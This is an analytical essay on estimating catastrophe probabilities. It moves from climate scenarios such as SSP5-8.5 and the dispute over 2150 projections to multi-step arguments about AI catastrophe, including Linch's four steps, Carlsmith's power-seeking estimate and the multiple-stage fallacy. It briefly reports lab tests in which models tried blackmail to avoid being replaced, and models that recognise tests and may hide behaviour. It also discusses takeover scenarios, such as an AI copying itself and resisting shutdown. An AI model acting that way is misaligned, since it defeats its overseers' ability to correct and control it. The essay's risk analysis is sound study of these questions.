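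A small example shows where the extra probability comes from. Suppose emissions can reach 60, 80 or 100 units, with probabilities of 90, 9.9 and 0.1 percent. Forcing equals emissions multiplied by the climate's response, which can be 0.8 (weak), 1 (typical) or 1.25 (strong), with probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 percent. Someone studies the 100-unit pathway, finds that it typically leads to a forcing of 100, and calls it "Scenario 100". How likely is a forcing of at least 100?

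- On the 100-unit pathway, a typical or strong response is enough. That contributes 0.1 percent × 90 percent = 0.09 percent.
- On the 80-unit pathway, only a strong response is enough, since 80 × 1.25 = 100. That contributes 9.9 percent × 10 percent = 0.99 percent.
- On the 60-unit pathway, even a strong response gives only 75, so it contributes nothing.

The total probability that forcing reaches 100 is 1.08 percent, almost eleven times the probability of the 100-unit emissions pathway. In eleven of every twelve such cases, emissions are only 80.

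Although the climate is as likely to respond weakly as strongly, uncertainty about its response raises the chance of crossing the threshold, because far more of the probability lies just below the threshold than above it. A strong response adds a tenth of the 9.9 percent just below, while a weak response removes a tenth of the 0.1 percent above. For an outcome that was already very likely, the same uncertainty lowers the probability. Emissions are certain to reach at least 60 units, but the chance that forcing reaches 60 is only 91 percent, because a weak response on the lowest pathway gives 48.

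Climate sensitivity is another uncertain link with the same effect, since temperature depends on it as well as on forcing. In 5 percent of Sarofim and colleagues' runs, warming in 2100 was above 4.2°C, which is not far below the IPCC's best estimate of 4.4°C for SSP5-8.5 late in the century. Warming close to that scenario's therefore has about a 1 in 20 chance, even though emissions as high as the scenario's have about a 3 in 10,000 chance.

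These figures are less exact than ten million runs might suggest. The 0.03 percent comes from only three of 10,000 emissions futures, and a different draw of that size could easily have contained one or six. Most full climate models also reach a forcing of about 8.9 by 2100 under SSP5-8.5, so the 8.5 threshold is lower than the forcing the scenario produces. This mismatch probably accounts for part of the eighteenfold gap.

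The experts' judgments may be wrong too. Sarofim and colleagues discuss a statistical method that gives very similar emissions to the experts' at the 95th percentile in 2100, but a median almost twice as high. They advise some skepticism about the probabilities, particularly at the extremes. They also note that FaIR leaves out thawing permafrost, which could add substantially to the warming.

A less obvious weakness is that Sarofim and colleagues combined every emissions future with every climate setting, which treats the two as independent. If the climate responded strongly, people might notice and cut emissions sooner, or might be too poor to keep burning as much fuel. In the small example, suppose a strong response leads people on the 80-unit pathway to stop at 70. Forcing then reaches only 87.5, and the whole 0.99 percent disappears. The rule that extra uncertainty makes rare outcomes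 more likely holds only if the new uncertainty is unrelated to the others, as they acknowledge.

Such estimates also go out of date. A 2009 MIT study implied a chance of more than 10 percent that forcing would exceed 8.5 by 2100. Sarofim and colleagues attribute most of the drop since then to lower expected emissions, due to new technology and policy. But the MIT researchers had assumed no climate policy, so some of the drop comes from including policy in the later estimates.

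### Ruling out a pathway without ruling out the warming

In the small example, proving the 100-unit pathway impossible would reduce the chance of reaching a forcing of 100 only from 1.08 percent to about 0.99 percent. Similarly, if there isn't enough cheap coal for RCP8.5, that rules out one route to very high warming but leaves the routes that combine lower emissions with a stronger response.

The proof can still change an estimate a lot, depending on how much of the estimate came from the refuted route. Someone who had treated the 100-unit pathway as business as usual would have put the chance of reaching 100 at 90 percent, and would now have to lower it to about 1 percent.

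In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, Dessler (2026) opposed a Trump administration proposal to remove most references to RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 from a national climate assessment. Dessler ran the much lower emissions of SSP2-4.5 through the climate model FaIR with 841 settings. In 0.5 percent of the runs, or about four, warming exceeded the median for SSP5-8.5. Dessler concluded that SSP5-8.5's temperatures are plausible even if its emissions are not.

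Four runs in 841 show that such warming is possible. Whether it is "plausible" is harder to say, because the scenario designers require a non-negligible likelihood but don't specify a threshold. Someone who considers one chance in 200 negligible could accept Dessler's calculation and still reject the conclusion.

The next round of climate modeling should give a better idea of how much the carbon cycle contributes. In earlier rounds, researchers gave the models fixed carbon dioxide concentrations, so the spread in the results left out uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. Most of the new runs will start from emissions instead.

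None of these researchers discuss AI, but the same reasoning applies to a threat model that describes one of several routes to a catastrophe. Showing that this route is improbable removes only its share of the risk. Someone who answers "then it will happen some other way" still has to say which way and how likely it is. Climate researchers could calculate the remaining risk because they had estimates of the other links in the chain, which they could test against more than a century of measurements.

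### The dispute over 2150

Sarofim and colleagues considered a high-end scenario relevant to policy if it had at least a 1 percent chance, while recognizing that others might choose a different threshold. The date matters as much as the threshold because carbon dioxide builds up in the air. The chance of a forcing of 8.5 is below 1 percent in 2100 but well above it in 2150. They therefore recommended keeping such a scenario in the next round, partly as a stand-in for the 22nd-century climate, though they did not recommend it for every purpose. Someone building a sea wall might do better to plan for a forcing of 6, which had a 25 percent chance, because an unnecessarily high wall wastes money.

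The designers dropped the 8.5 scenario but asked modelers to run the new scenarios to 2150. They released the emissions data on September 1, 2026, and Hausfather (2026) then ran all seven scenarios through the FaIR climate model in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. In the Medium scenario, which assumes 2025 policies continue, median warming in 2100 was 2.9°C, with 90 percent of runs between 2.2 and 3.9°C. The chance of reaching 4°C was about 3 percent by 2100 and 25 percent by 2150. In the High scenario, the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 was about 60 percent.

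Unlike Sarofim and colleagues' results, these percentages cover only uncertainty about the climate. They assume that emissions follow the scenario, and the designers don't say how likely that is. If someone gave Medium a 50 percent chance and High a 10 percent chance, the two would contribute 18.5 percentage points to the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 (12.5 from Medium and 6 from High). With chances of 20 and 2 percent, they would contribute 6.2 points.

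On September 22 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells wrote in the *New York Times* that a "new round of forecasts" was "pretty alarming". A companion post, *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk* (Hausfather 2026), gave slightly higher odds than the earlier analysis. It put the chance of more than 3°C of warming by 2150 at 77 percent on the world's current path, and the chance of more than 4°C at about 30 percent. Hausfather argues that central estimates such as 2.9°C hide large uncertainties about feedbacks and climate sensitivity, and that governments could also weaken their policies.

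Roger Pielke Jr., one of the two authors who had called the misuse of scenarios a failure of scientific integrity, replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, 2026). He objected that the numbers were projections conditional on scenarios, not forecasts, and that they came from Hausfather's own analysis. His main objection was to the years after 2100. Emissions up to 2100 come from models of energy use and the economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues used simple rules to extend them past 2100, because they considered social and economic conditions too uncertain by then for those models to be much use. Under these rules, emissions in the Medium scenario fall after 2100 and reach net zero by 2250, while those in the High scenario level off and stay there until 2180.

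Pielke considered the extensions entirely appropriate for exploring how the climate behaves over centuries, but not for forecasting. Pielke called using them for forecasts a Trojan horse for bringing back the retired RCP8.5 scenario, noting that High's cumulative emissions by 2150 are almost the same as RCP8.5's by 2100. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* supports this comparison, putting the High scenario's temperature around 2150 at the level researchers had previously projected for 2100.

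Pielke is right that no one has modeled today's policies out to 2150, and that "forecasts" was the wrong word. Hausfather had cautioned three weeks earlier against treating the Medium scenario as a forecast. But a projection based on a simple rule can still be informative if readers know the rule. By Pielke's figures, Medium's extension adds about 1,300 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 2100 and 2150. That averages 26 billion tons a year, about two thirds of today's rate. The 25 percent applies only if those emissions occur, and readers can judge whether that seems likely.

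Pielke also overstated the case by writing that the op-ed gave 3°C of warming a 75 percent likelihood "this century". The passage he quotes gives it about even odds by 2100 and a 75 percent chance by 2150. Very high warming doesn't depend entirely on the extensions, since 4°C by 2100 has about a 3 percent chance even in the Medium scenario. But the 4°C figure is alarming mostly because of the extra fifty years, which raise the chance from 3 to 25 percent.

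Sarofim and colleagues' figure of 6.9 percent for 2150 is less open to Pielke's objection, because their emissions futures also had probabilities for the years after 2100. Those probabilities are based on experts' guesses about economies more than a century away, and Grübler and Nakicenovic distrusted numbers of this kind.

Pielke (2026) prefers a lower figure, a median warming of 2.1°C in 2100. *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* reaches it by selecting the scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term energy projections, none of which has a central estimate above 3°C. This selection removes scenarios that have already proved wrong. But 2.1°C is still the median of a set of scenarios that were not designed to be equally likely, and using central estimates leaves out the chance that the climate responds strongly to emissions.

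## Finding the steps that an AI argument leaves without a number

Climate researchers had estimates for every link in the emissions chain, but arguments about AI catastrophe rarely include an estimate for every step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. The scenarios in this work have become more sophisticated, but researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to them. Anyone estimating how likely such a catastrophe is must first identify which steps the argument needs and which of those nobody has estimated.

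### How to write out the steps

1. Write down every step the conclusion needs, including the ones the author takes for granted.
2. Define each step as an event with a date and a threshold, so that people could later agree on whether it had happened.
3. State what the step is conditional on, which is normally everything above it on the list.
4. Name the kind of evidence behind it: a measurement, an experiment, expert judgment or an analogy.
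5. Mark every step that has no estimate.

The probability of harm can change greatly depending on how it is defined. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the probability that one interaction with an AI system causes harm from the probability that at least one interaction causes harm during the year. If the first is one in a billion, and people have a billion independent interactions with the system in a year, the second is about 63 percent.

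A well-defined question also specifies the conditions it assumes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a study that showed cybersecurity experts increasingly hard tasks. For each task, the experts estimated how likely attackers would be to complete a particular step of a cyberattack if they had an AI model that could solve the task. The experts therefore didn't have to guess when such a model would exist.

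Vague conditions can cause what look like disagreements about the facts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated an expert survey about ransomware with panels of AI models instead of human experts, and found a systematic gap between the two sets of estimates. They used the models' written reasons to trace the gap to an ambiguity about what one of the questions assumed. When they clarified the question and asked again, the estimates were consistent.

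The first item on the list is the hardest to get right. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone* argues that someone who breaks a claim such as "scaling continues" into requirements will probably forget some of them, which makes the calculated probability too high. They will probably also forget some alternative ways for the claim to come true, which makes the probability too low. They may end up with a number they don't believe.

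### Linch's four-step case

*The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026) gives a short argument that is good to practice on. The first step is that the largest technology companies are building AI that will become better than people at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The second is that many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world. The third is that nobody can specify what they will want or verify what they will do. The fourth is "This can all end very badly."

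Getting from there to an existential catastrophe takes at least seven events. Linch says superhuman AI might take 3 years or 30, so the list below uses 30.

| Event, assuming all the earlier ones | In the essay | Evidence Linch offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2056, AI outperforms people at almost all economically and militarily important tasks | Stated | Company plans and spending, past progress, forecasts that proved too slow |
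| 2. Companies or governments let many such systems pursue goals with little supervision | Stated | Coding agents already in use, robots, commercial and military incentives |
| 3. Some of the systems have goals their makers did not intend, and tests fail to reveal this | Mostly stated | Lab tests in which models attempted blackmail, models that recognize tests |
| 4. Those goals conflict with human survival or human control | Implied | Hypothetical examples |
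| 5. The systems can overcome people and any other AI that opposes them | Implied | Their greater ability |
| 6. They cause a catastrophe on the scale of civilization | Stated as a possibility | Reasoning about what such systems would have a motive to do |
| 7. The loss is permanent | Implied | None |

None of the seven steps has a numerical probability. Linch comes closest on the first, writing that the companies will "probably" succeed if nobody stops them. Whether anyone will stop them is also a step without an estimate, and the essay ends by discussing regulation and an international pause, either of which might do so.

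Nearly all the numbers in the essay concern what AI could do by early 2026. One example is an estimate that AI was writing between 11 and 31 percent of new Python code by December 2024. Such numbers support the first event and, to some extent, the second. A reader who finds them convincing may feel more confident about the whole argument than the numbers justify.

Current systems provide evidence only up to about the third event. In lab tests, models have tried to blackmail developers to avoid being replaced, which is evidence that training can leave behavior nobody wanted. Extrapolating from these tests to far more capable systems could overstate the risk, because companies may get better at training, or understate it, because models that recognize tests may already be hiding worse behavior.

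The fourth event is the easiest to miss because the essay's wording changes. Linch concludes the third step by saying that AI systems will have goals "at least somewhat different from human goals". A few paragraphs later, the goals are "different enough" for the systems to reshape the world for their own purposes. A system that flatters its users more than its makers wanted also has somewhat different goals, but nobody expects it to end civilization. Linch answers that even a slight difference is dangerous in a system that is capable enough and acts on its goals. That may be right, but it needs its own argument, because a capable system could pursue a slightly wrong goal within limits that people can tolerate.

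The conclusion shifts in a similar way. "This can all end very badly" is a claim about what is possible, and it's hard to dispute. By the end, Linch describes people not getting what they want as "the default outcome", which implies a high probability, but Linch doesn't give one in between. The description of RCP8.5 changed in much the same way, from a high-end scenario to "business as usual", though Linch doesn't discuss climate research.

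Linch's stated aim is to show that most people should be significantly worried, not to calculate a probability, so the unnumbered events only need to be reasonably likely. Linch also acknowledges that the companies' safety work might succeed. Some longer arguments, such as Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, do put a probability on every step.

### From catastrophe to permanent loss

People often skip the seventh event because a catastrophe that wrecks civilization already sounds final. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats it as a separate claim and lists three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster could kill billions of people without leading to any of the three, because people live in many places and some depend much less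 than others on the infrastructure that would fail.

Their accounting is:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes, given that the catastrophe happens. The last term covers cases such as people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. That could happen without any disaster, so leaving the term out amounts to assuming its probability is zero.

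Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but invented ones show how much the risk of permanent loss depends on Q. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent. One thinks humanity would very probably recover and sets Q at 90 percent, so the catastrophe adds 1 percentage point to the risk of permanent loss. The other sets Q at 20 percent, so it adds 8 points. They could argue for a long time about the catastrophe without noticing that they agree on its probability and differ only on the chance of recovery.

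The right value of Q depends on the cause. After a pandemic, there may be nobody trying to prevent a recovery, whereas after a takeover the AI systems responsible would still be there and could prevent one. Recoveries from historical disasters are therefore weak evidence about Linch's scenario, in which Q might be close to zero. That value still needs an argument, because Sienicki and Sienicki are right that showing damage is severe doesn't show it is permanent.

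Q can also fall while the world becomes safer. Suppose 10 in 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and humanity recovers in 8 of those 10. New safeguards then prevent 6 of the 8 recoverable catastrophes and 1 of the 2 permanent ones. Q drops from 80 percent to 67 percent, even though the risk of a permanent catastrophe has halved.

### Attempts to supply the structure

Several groups have tried to write out the missing steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has a flowchart for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart includes a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is AI displacing human labor, and the consequence is people losing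 their autonomy.

The steps of the sudden version are harder to specify. According to the paper, people who argue for it usually present catastrophe as the default result of building superintelligence and don't describe how it would physically happen. The flowchart's steps come from a work of fiction in which an AI makes bioweapons and drones, and the paper concedes that some readers may find them unrealistic. The paper's historical precedent, the Chilean coup of 1973, was carried out entirely by humans. The flowcharts show where someone could intervene, but the paper gives none of the steps a probability.

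A project at AI Safety Camp, a research program, left the numbers to its users. As Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains, users of the project's website choose a danger and a time frame and then work through a tree with four branching points:

- Does AI make the danger more likely?
- If so, does most of the danger come from one AI or from several?
- If from one, does that AI have an internal model of the danger?
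- If it does, does it expect its actions to bring the danger about?

The project's second post, also called *We made a map of the Doom Debate*, specifies that the branches at each point must not overlap and that their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Users also enter the probability of catastrophe on each branch, and the website calculates the total and can show which disagreements matter most. In one example, raising the chance of catastrophe from multiple AIs from 10 to 15 percent increases a person's total by 2.2 percentage points. While building the tree, the team also found a path they had mostly overlooked, in which a powerful AI with good goals makes a mistake.

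But the tree sorts catastrophes by type and includes little detail about how they unfold. A single number, the chance of catastrophe given one dominant AI that expects to cause it, would cover most of Linch's argument from the third event onward. Readers of Herrington's post noticed other gaps, including how fast AI will advance, whether current methods of aligning it will keep working, and whether governments will respond. The first branching point, whether "AI made the danger more likely", also lacks a clear definition. Nobody could check it afterward, and Herrington says the team debated its meaning several times. The website includes ready-made worldviews for prominent people, but an AI estimated them from public statements, and those people have not endorsed them.

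In *Are we locked into p(doom)*, a participant recalls that an earlier version of the tree had a branch with two steps, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development". Both were arguably certain already, so assigning them probabilities was nearly meaningless.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, where engineers trace a sequence of failures and estimate its probability. It comes with a workbook that guides assessors through possible hazards and has them document their assumptions and evidence. They place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, for example an order of magnitude, because AI has no long record of failures from which to calculate more precise figures. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

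Giving such bands is more honest than giving exact percentages, but multiplying them quickly widens the range. If each of three steps has a conditional probability between 1 and 10 percent, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The assessors must still choose the bands by judgment, but others can see what they assumed.

### Attempts to supply the numbers

Researchers have made the most progress in putting numbers on misuse, particularly cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing every step, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers estimated the risk without AI from records of past attacks and expert review. To estimate what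 AI adds, they asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks would change each factor. The experts answered, discussed their disagreements and answered again.

That panel covered only one of the nine risk models. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used AI models to simulate experts, and one person checked for implausible answers. In seven of the nine risk models, the estimates implied that the best AI of the time had increased the total risk. Human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the humans, but they often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and expressed less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

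Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels using the two leading models they tested were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. The ranges the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

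Filling a gap in a table of scores is also much easier than estimating whether real attackers would succeed, because similar agents have similar scores. Lorenz and Fritz also used AI panels to repeat three surveys of human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The AI panels agreed with the experts on most questions. The two groups diverged most on open-ended counts and long-range projections, where every panel was least certain. Estimates for Linch's later events are also long-range projections, and no benchmark resembles those events.

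For biological attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attacker completes every stage, and the expected number of casualties. Each stage's probability assumes success at all the earlier stages, as the chain rule requires, but the estimates may still be poor.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) breaks a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It then gives a subjective judgment of how plausible it is that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, would make each step easier. But a step can become easier and still be unlikely to succeed. If AI doubled the chance of success at the design stage from 1 to 2 percent, attackers would still fail there 98 percent of the time. Anyone who multiplied these judgments together as if they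 were probabilities of success would get a meaningless result.

### The same test on a reassuring argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an argument that often appears in the media. According to this argument, a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. Because people can intervene at each checkpoint, they can prevent the catastrophe.

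This argument also moves from "can" to something stronger. Like the claim that people could always switch off a dangerous system, it depends on people recognizing the danger, agreeing to act and succeeding in time, but it includes no probability for any of these steps. Swoboda and colleagues identify the first two as hidden assumptions behind the most promising checkpoint, the decision not to build a dangerous system. They doubt that people would recognize the danger, because new abilities have appeared in AI models unexpectedly and developers understand little about how the models work. As evidence against cooperation, they note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023. One refusal before any disaster is weak evidence of what companies would do after one, but the reassuring argument includes no evidence that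 they would cooperate.

A strength of the argument is that one successful intervention is enough. If each of the five checkpoints had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping the threat, all five would fail only about 3 percent of the time. But suppose no intervention can work unless people recognize the danger, and there is a 60 percent chance that they will. All five would then fail at least 40 percent of the time, no matter how good the off switch is.

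Swoboda and colleagues' reply also has gaps. They argue that once a superintelligence exists, the remaining checkpoints are unlikely to help, since it could hack its way to weapons, copy itself to other computers and prepare for attempts to shut it down. They infer these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence, and have no evidence from current systems that an AI could do all of this before anyone stopped it. An AI that is only somewhat more capable than people might fail at one of these things, and the reply gives no number for how much more capable it would need to be to succeed at all of them.

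Researchers could estimate some of the numbers missing from both sides' arguments. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behavior in time, and the chance that an intervention works once they have. Results from tests on today's systems might not apply to much more capable ones, but they would give both sides a better starting point than intuition.

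### The objection that the numbers are false precision

A figure such as 60 percent for recognizing the danger can look like knowledge when it is only a guess. Shendruk's complaint about "a hunch with a percent sign" applies to single steps as much as to a total, and multiplying seven hunches may make the result seem more authoritative than any of them. Murray and colleagues' warning about their own figures supports this objection, especially since they were working on cyberattacks, for which there are plenty of past cases.

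Anyone who acts on Linch's argument, or dismisses it, is still guessing whether the unnumbered events are likely, much as users of climate scenarios did. Giving an event a probability of zero is also a guess, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that someone who relies only on observed frequencies may do this for anything that hasn't happened yet. Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain numbers because the numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

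A reader can work backward from a total estimate instead of inventing a number for each missing step. Suppose a reader gives the first three events in Linch's argument conditional probabilities of 80, 90 and 50 percent, or 36 percent for all three. If the same reader thinks this path has a 20 percent chance of ending in permanent loss, the other four events must have a combined probability of about 56 percent, or an average of about 86 percent each. A second reader who accepts the same first three numbers but puts the total at 1 percent needs an average of about 41 percent. Both can then check whether they believe those averages, without claiming precise knowledge of the last four events.

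The list may also be incomplete, which is a more serious problem than false precision. In nuclear engineering, assessors can specify most of the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues say that assessors can't do this for advanced AI, which has general abilities and operates in open-ended settings. Rounding the result or giving a range doesn't account for a path that nobody thought of.

Some steps may also be so uncertain that a number adds little. If a reader can't say whether the chance that AI systems could overcome all opposition is closer to 5 percent or 95 percent, the estimated probability of that path could vary by a factor of 19, and better evidence about the other steps would not narrow that range.

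## Multiplying the stages of a single path

Linch gave no probability for any of the seven events. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides a similar argument into six stages and assigns a probability to each. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the chance that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier stages have happened, as the chain rule requires.

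| Stage, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Total if ten points lower | Total if ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power would help it, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
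| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. The last two columns show the total when one stage changes by ten percentage points and the others stay the same. The change matters most at stages with low probabilities, because ten points is a larger share of them. Raising stage 3 from 40 to 50 percent increases the total by a quarter, while raising stage 2 from 80 to 90 percent increases it by an eighth.

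Stages 3 and 5 therefore need the closest checking. At stage 3, Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but he is less sure how difficult it is to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet. A dangerous system might pass its tests by pretending to be safe, but that is a fairly specific behavior, and developers will be looking for it. At stage 5, he notes that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than all of humanity being disempowered. But if AI systems had already done that much damage by seeking power, he thinks the situation would look dire.

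No single change in the table moves the total far from 5 percent, but small changes in the same direction compound. Raising every stage by ten points, with the last capped at 100 percent, gives a total of 12.7 percent, and lowering every stage by ten points gives 1.6 percent.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He didn't define the stages precisely enough for anyone to bet on them, and his best guess for the total moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also had more general doubts, because the whole story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go" and most such visions of the future turn out wrong, and because he talked about AI risk mostly with people who already worried about it.

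In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 percent. Progress in AI can't easily account for all of that increase, because even a probability of 100 percent for stage 1 would raise the product only to 7.9 percent. He probably raised the probabilities of some later stages too.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a discussion of Carlsmith's draft, thought the draft's original estimate of 5 percent was much too confident. It implies 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. It is normal to be that confident that a very specific disaster won't happen, such as a particular bridge collapsing next year, but to the commenter the world looked like one where this disaster happens. Carlsmith and the commenter disagreed about which outcome needs special explanation, and multiplying the probabilities of the stages doesn't settle that.

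### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician behind the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from an early "free-for-all" through the first primaries to a possible fight at the convention. Yudkowsky writes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage. Multiplying those six chances gives about 1.6 percent.

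By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures gave him a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each one too low a conditional probability. Silver's 2 percent may still have been a reasonable estimate in August 2015, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's text, acknowledges. It says Silver's mistake was to think that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only even odds at each of the next two.

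Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages happening. Silver was probably picturing Trump in March as the same weak candidate he saw in August. But if Trump won the early primaries, he was a stronger candidate than Silver had believed, and so was more likely to win the later ones. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule make this mistake, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one.

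People also forget that the outcome may have other routes, which make some of the listed stages unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the primaries to avoid the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage. Carlsmith accepts that his own argument has this problem and calls his total a lower bound. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

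The last problem is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose someone splits an event with a 90 percent chance of happening into 20 stages. The conditional probabilities must average about 99.5 percent to give the right answer. If the person never goes above 95 percent for any stage, they will get 36 percent or less. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, and that anyone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

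Silver gave a different explanation of his error. In a passage quoted by The Advocate, he wrote that, unlike most of the site's forecasts, the early estimates did not come from a statistical model. They were "educated guesses", and making them was "acting like pundits". In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the neuroscientist and election forecaster Sam Wang (2016) agreed and added that the data had pointed toward Trump for a long time. On this account, Silver should have looked at the polls, and the number of stages mattered less.

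The two explanations are compatible, since guessing a probability for each stage can easily introduce the errors Yudkowsky describes. Silver later thought his starting estimate should have been 10 to 12 percent. Fortune (2016) reports that he had reached 12 or 13 percent by early January, before anyone had voted. Six stages at 70 percent each would have given him 11.8 percent at the outset. The seemingly small error of guessing 50 percent instead of 70 at each stage makes the total more than seven times too low.

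### How a hidden factor changes the product

Suppose someone gives each of six stages a 50 percent chance. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all six is 1.6 percent.

Now suppose that a hidden factor affects all of them. In Trump's case it might be whether he is a very good campaigner. Half the time the factor is favorable and every stage has a 90 percent chance. The other half of the time it is unfavorable and every stage has a 10 percent chance. Each stage on its own still has a 50 percent chance (half of 90 plus half of 10), but the chance of passing all six is now:

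0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.266, or about 27 percent

That is seventeen times as high. Almost all of it comes from the favorable half, where six stages at 90 percent give 53 percent.

Working through the chain one stage at a time shows what Yudkowsky means by changing one's mind enough. The first stage has a 50 percent chance. Passing it makes the factor 90 percent likely to be favorable, which raises the chance of passing the second stage to 82 percent. The third has an 89 percent chance, and the last three have about 90 percent each. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives 27 percent again. The chain rule therefore gives the right answer here, but only if one is willing to raise the estimate for the second stage from 50 percent to 82 after a single success.

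The size of the effect depends on how strong the hidden factor is. If it moves the probability of each stage only to 70 or 30 percent, the combined probability is 5.9 percent. A critic who objects that the stages of an argument are correlated should therefore name the factor and say roughly how much it changes the probability of each stage.

### Soares's numbers and the other reviews

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, made the sharpest criticism of Carlsmith's method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He starts from a shorter, three-stage version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix: people can build the systems, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith gives these stages probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to just under 5 percent.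 Soares gives them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent.

Soares suspects that the number of stages, more than the evidence, produced Carlsmith's answer. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage about 50 percent. Multiplying six such stages gives 1.6 percent and multiplying three gives 12.5 percent, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. Soares found a trace of the same problem in his own numbers, as his total fell from 77 to 69 percent when he quickly estimated all six stages.

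Splitting an argument more finely shouldn't change the answer, so the gap is a sign of error, though a small one. The same error is harder to show in Carlsmith's numbers. His three-stage and six-stage versions agree closely, but he deliberately made them consistent, so their agreement isn't an independent check. He also doubted that the shorter version removed much of the bias.

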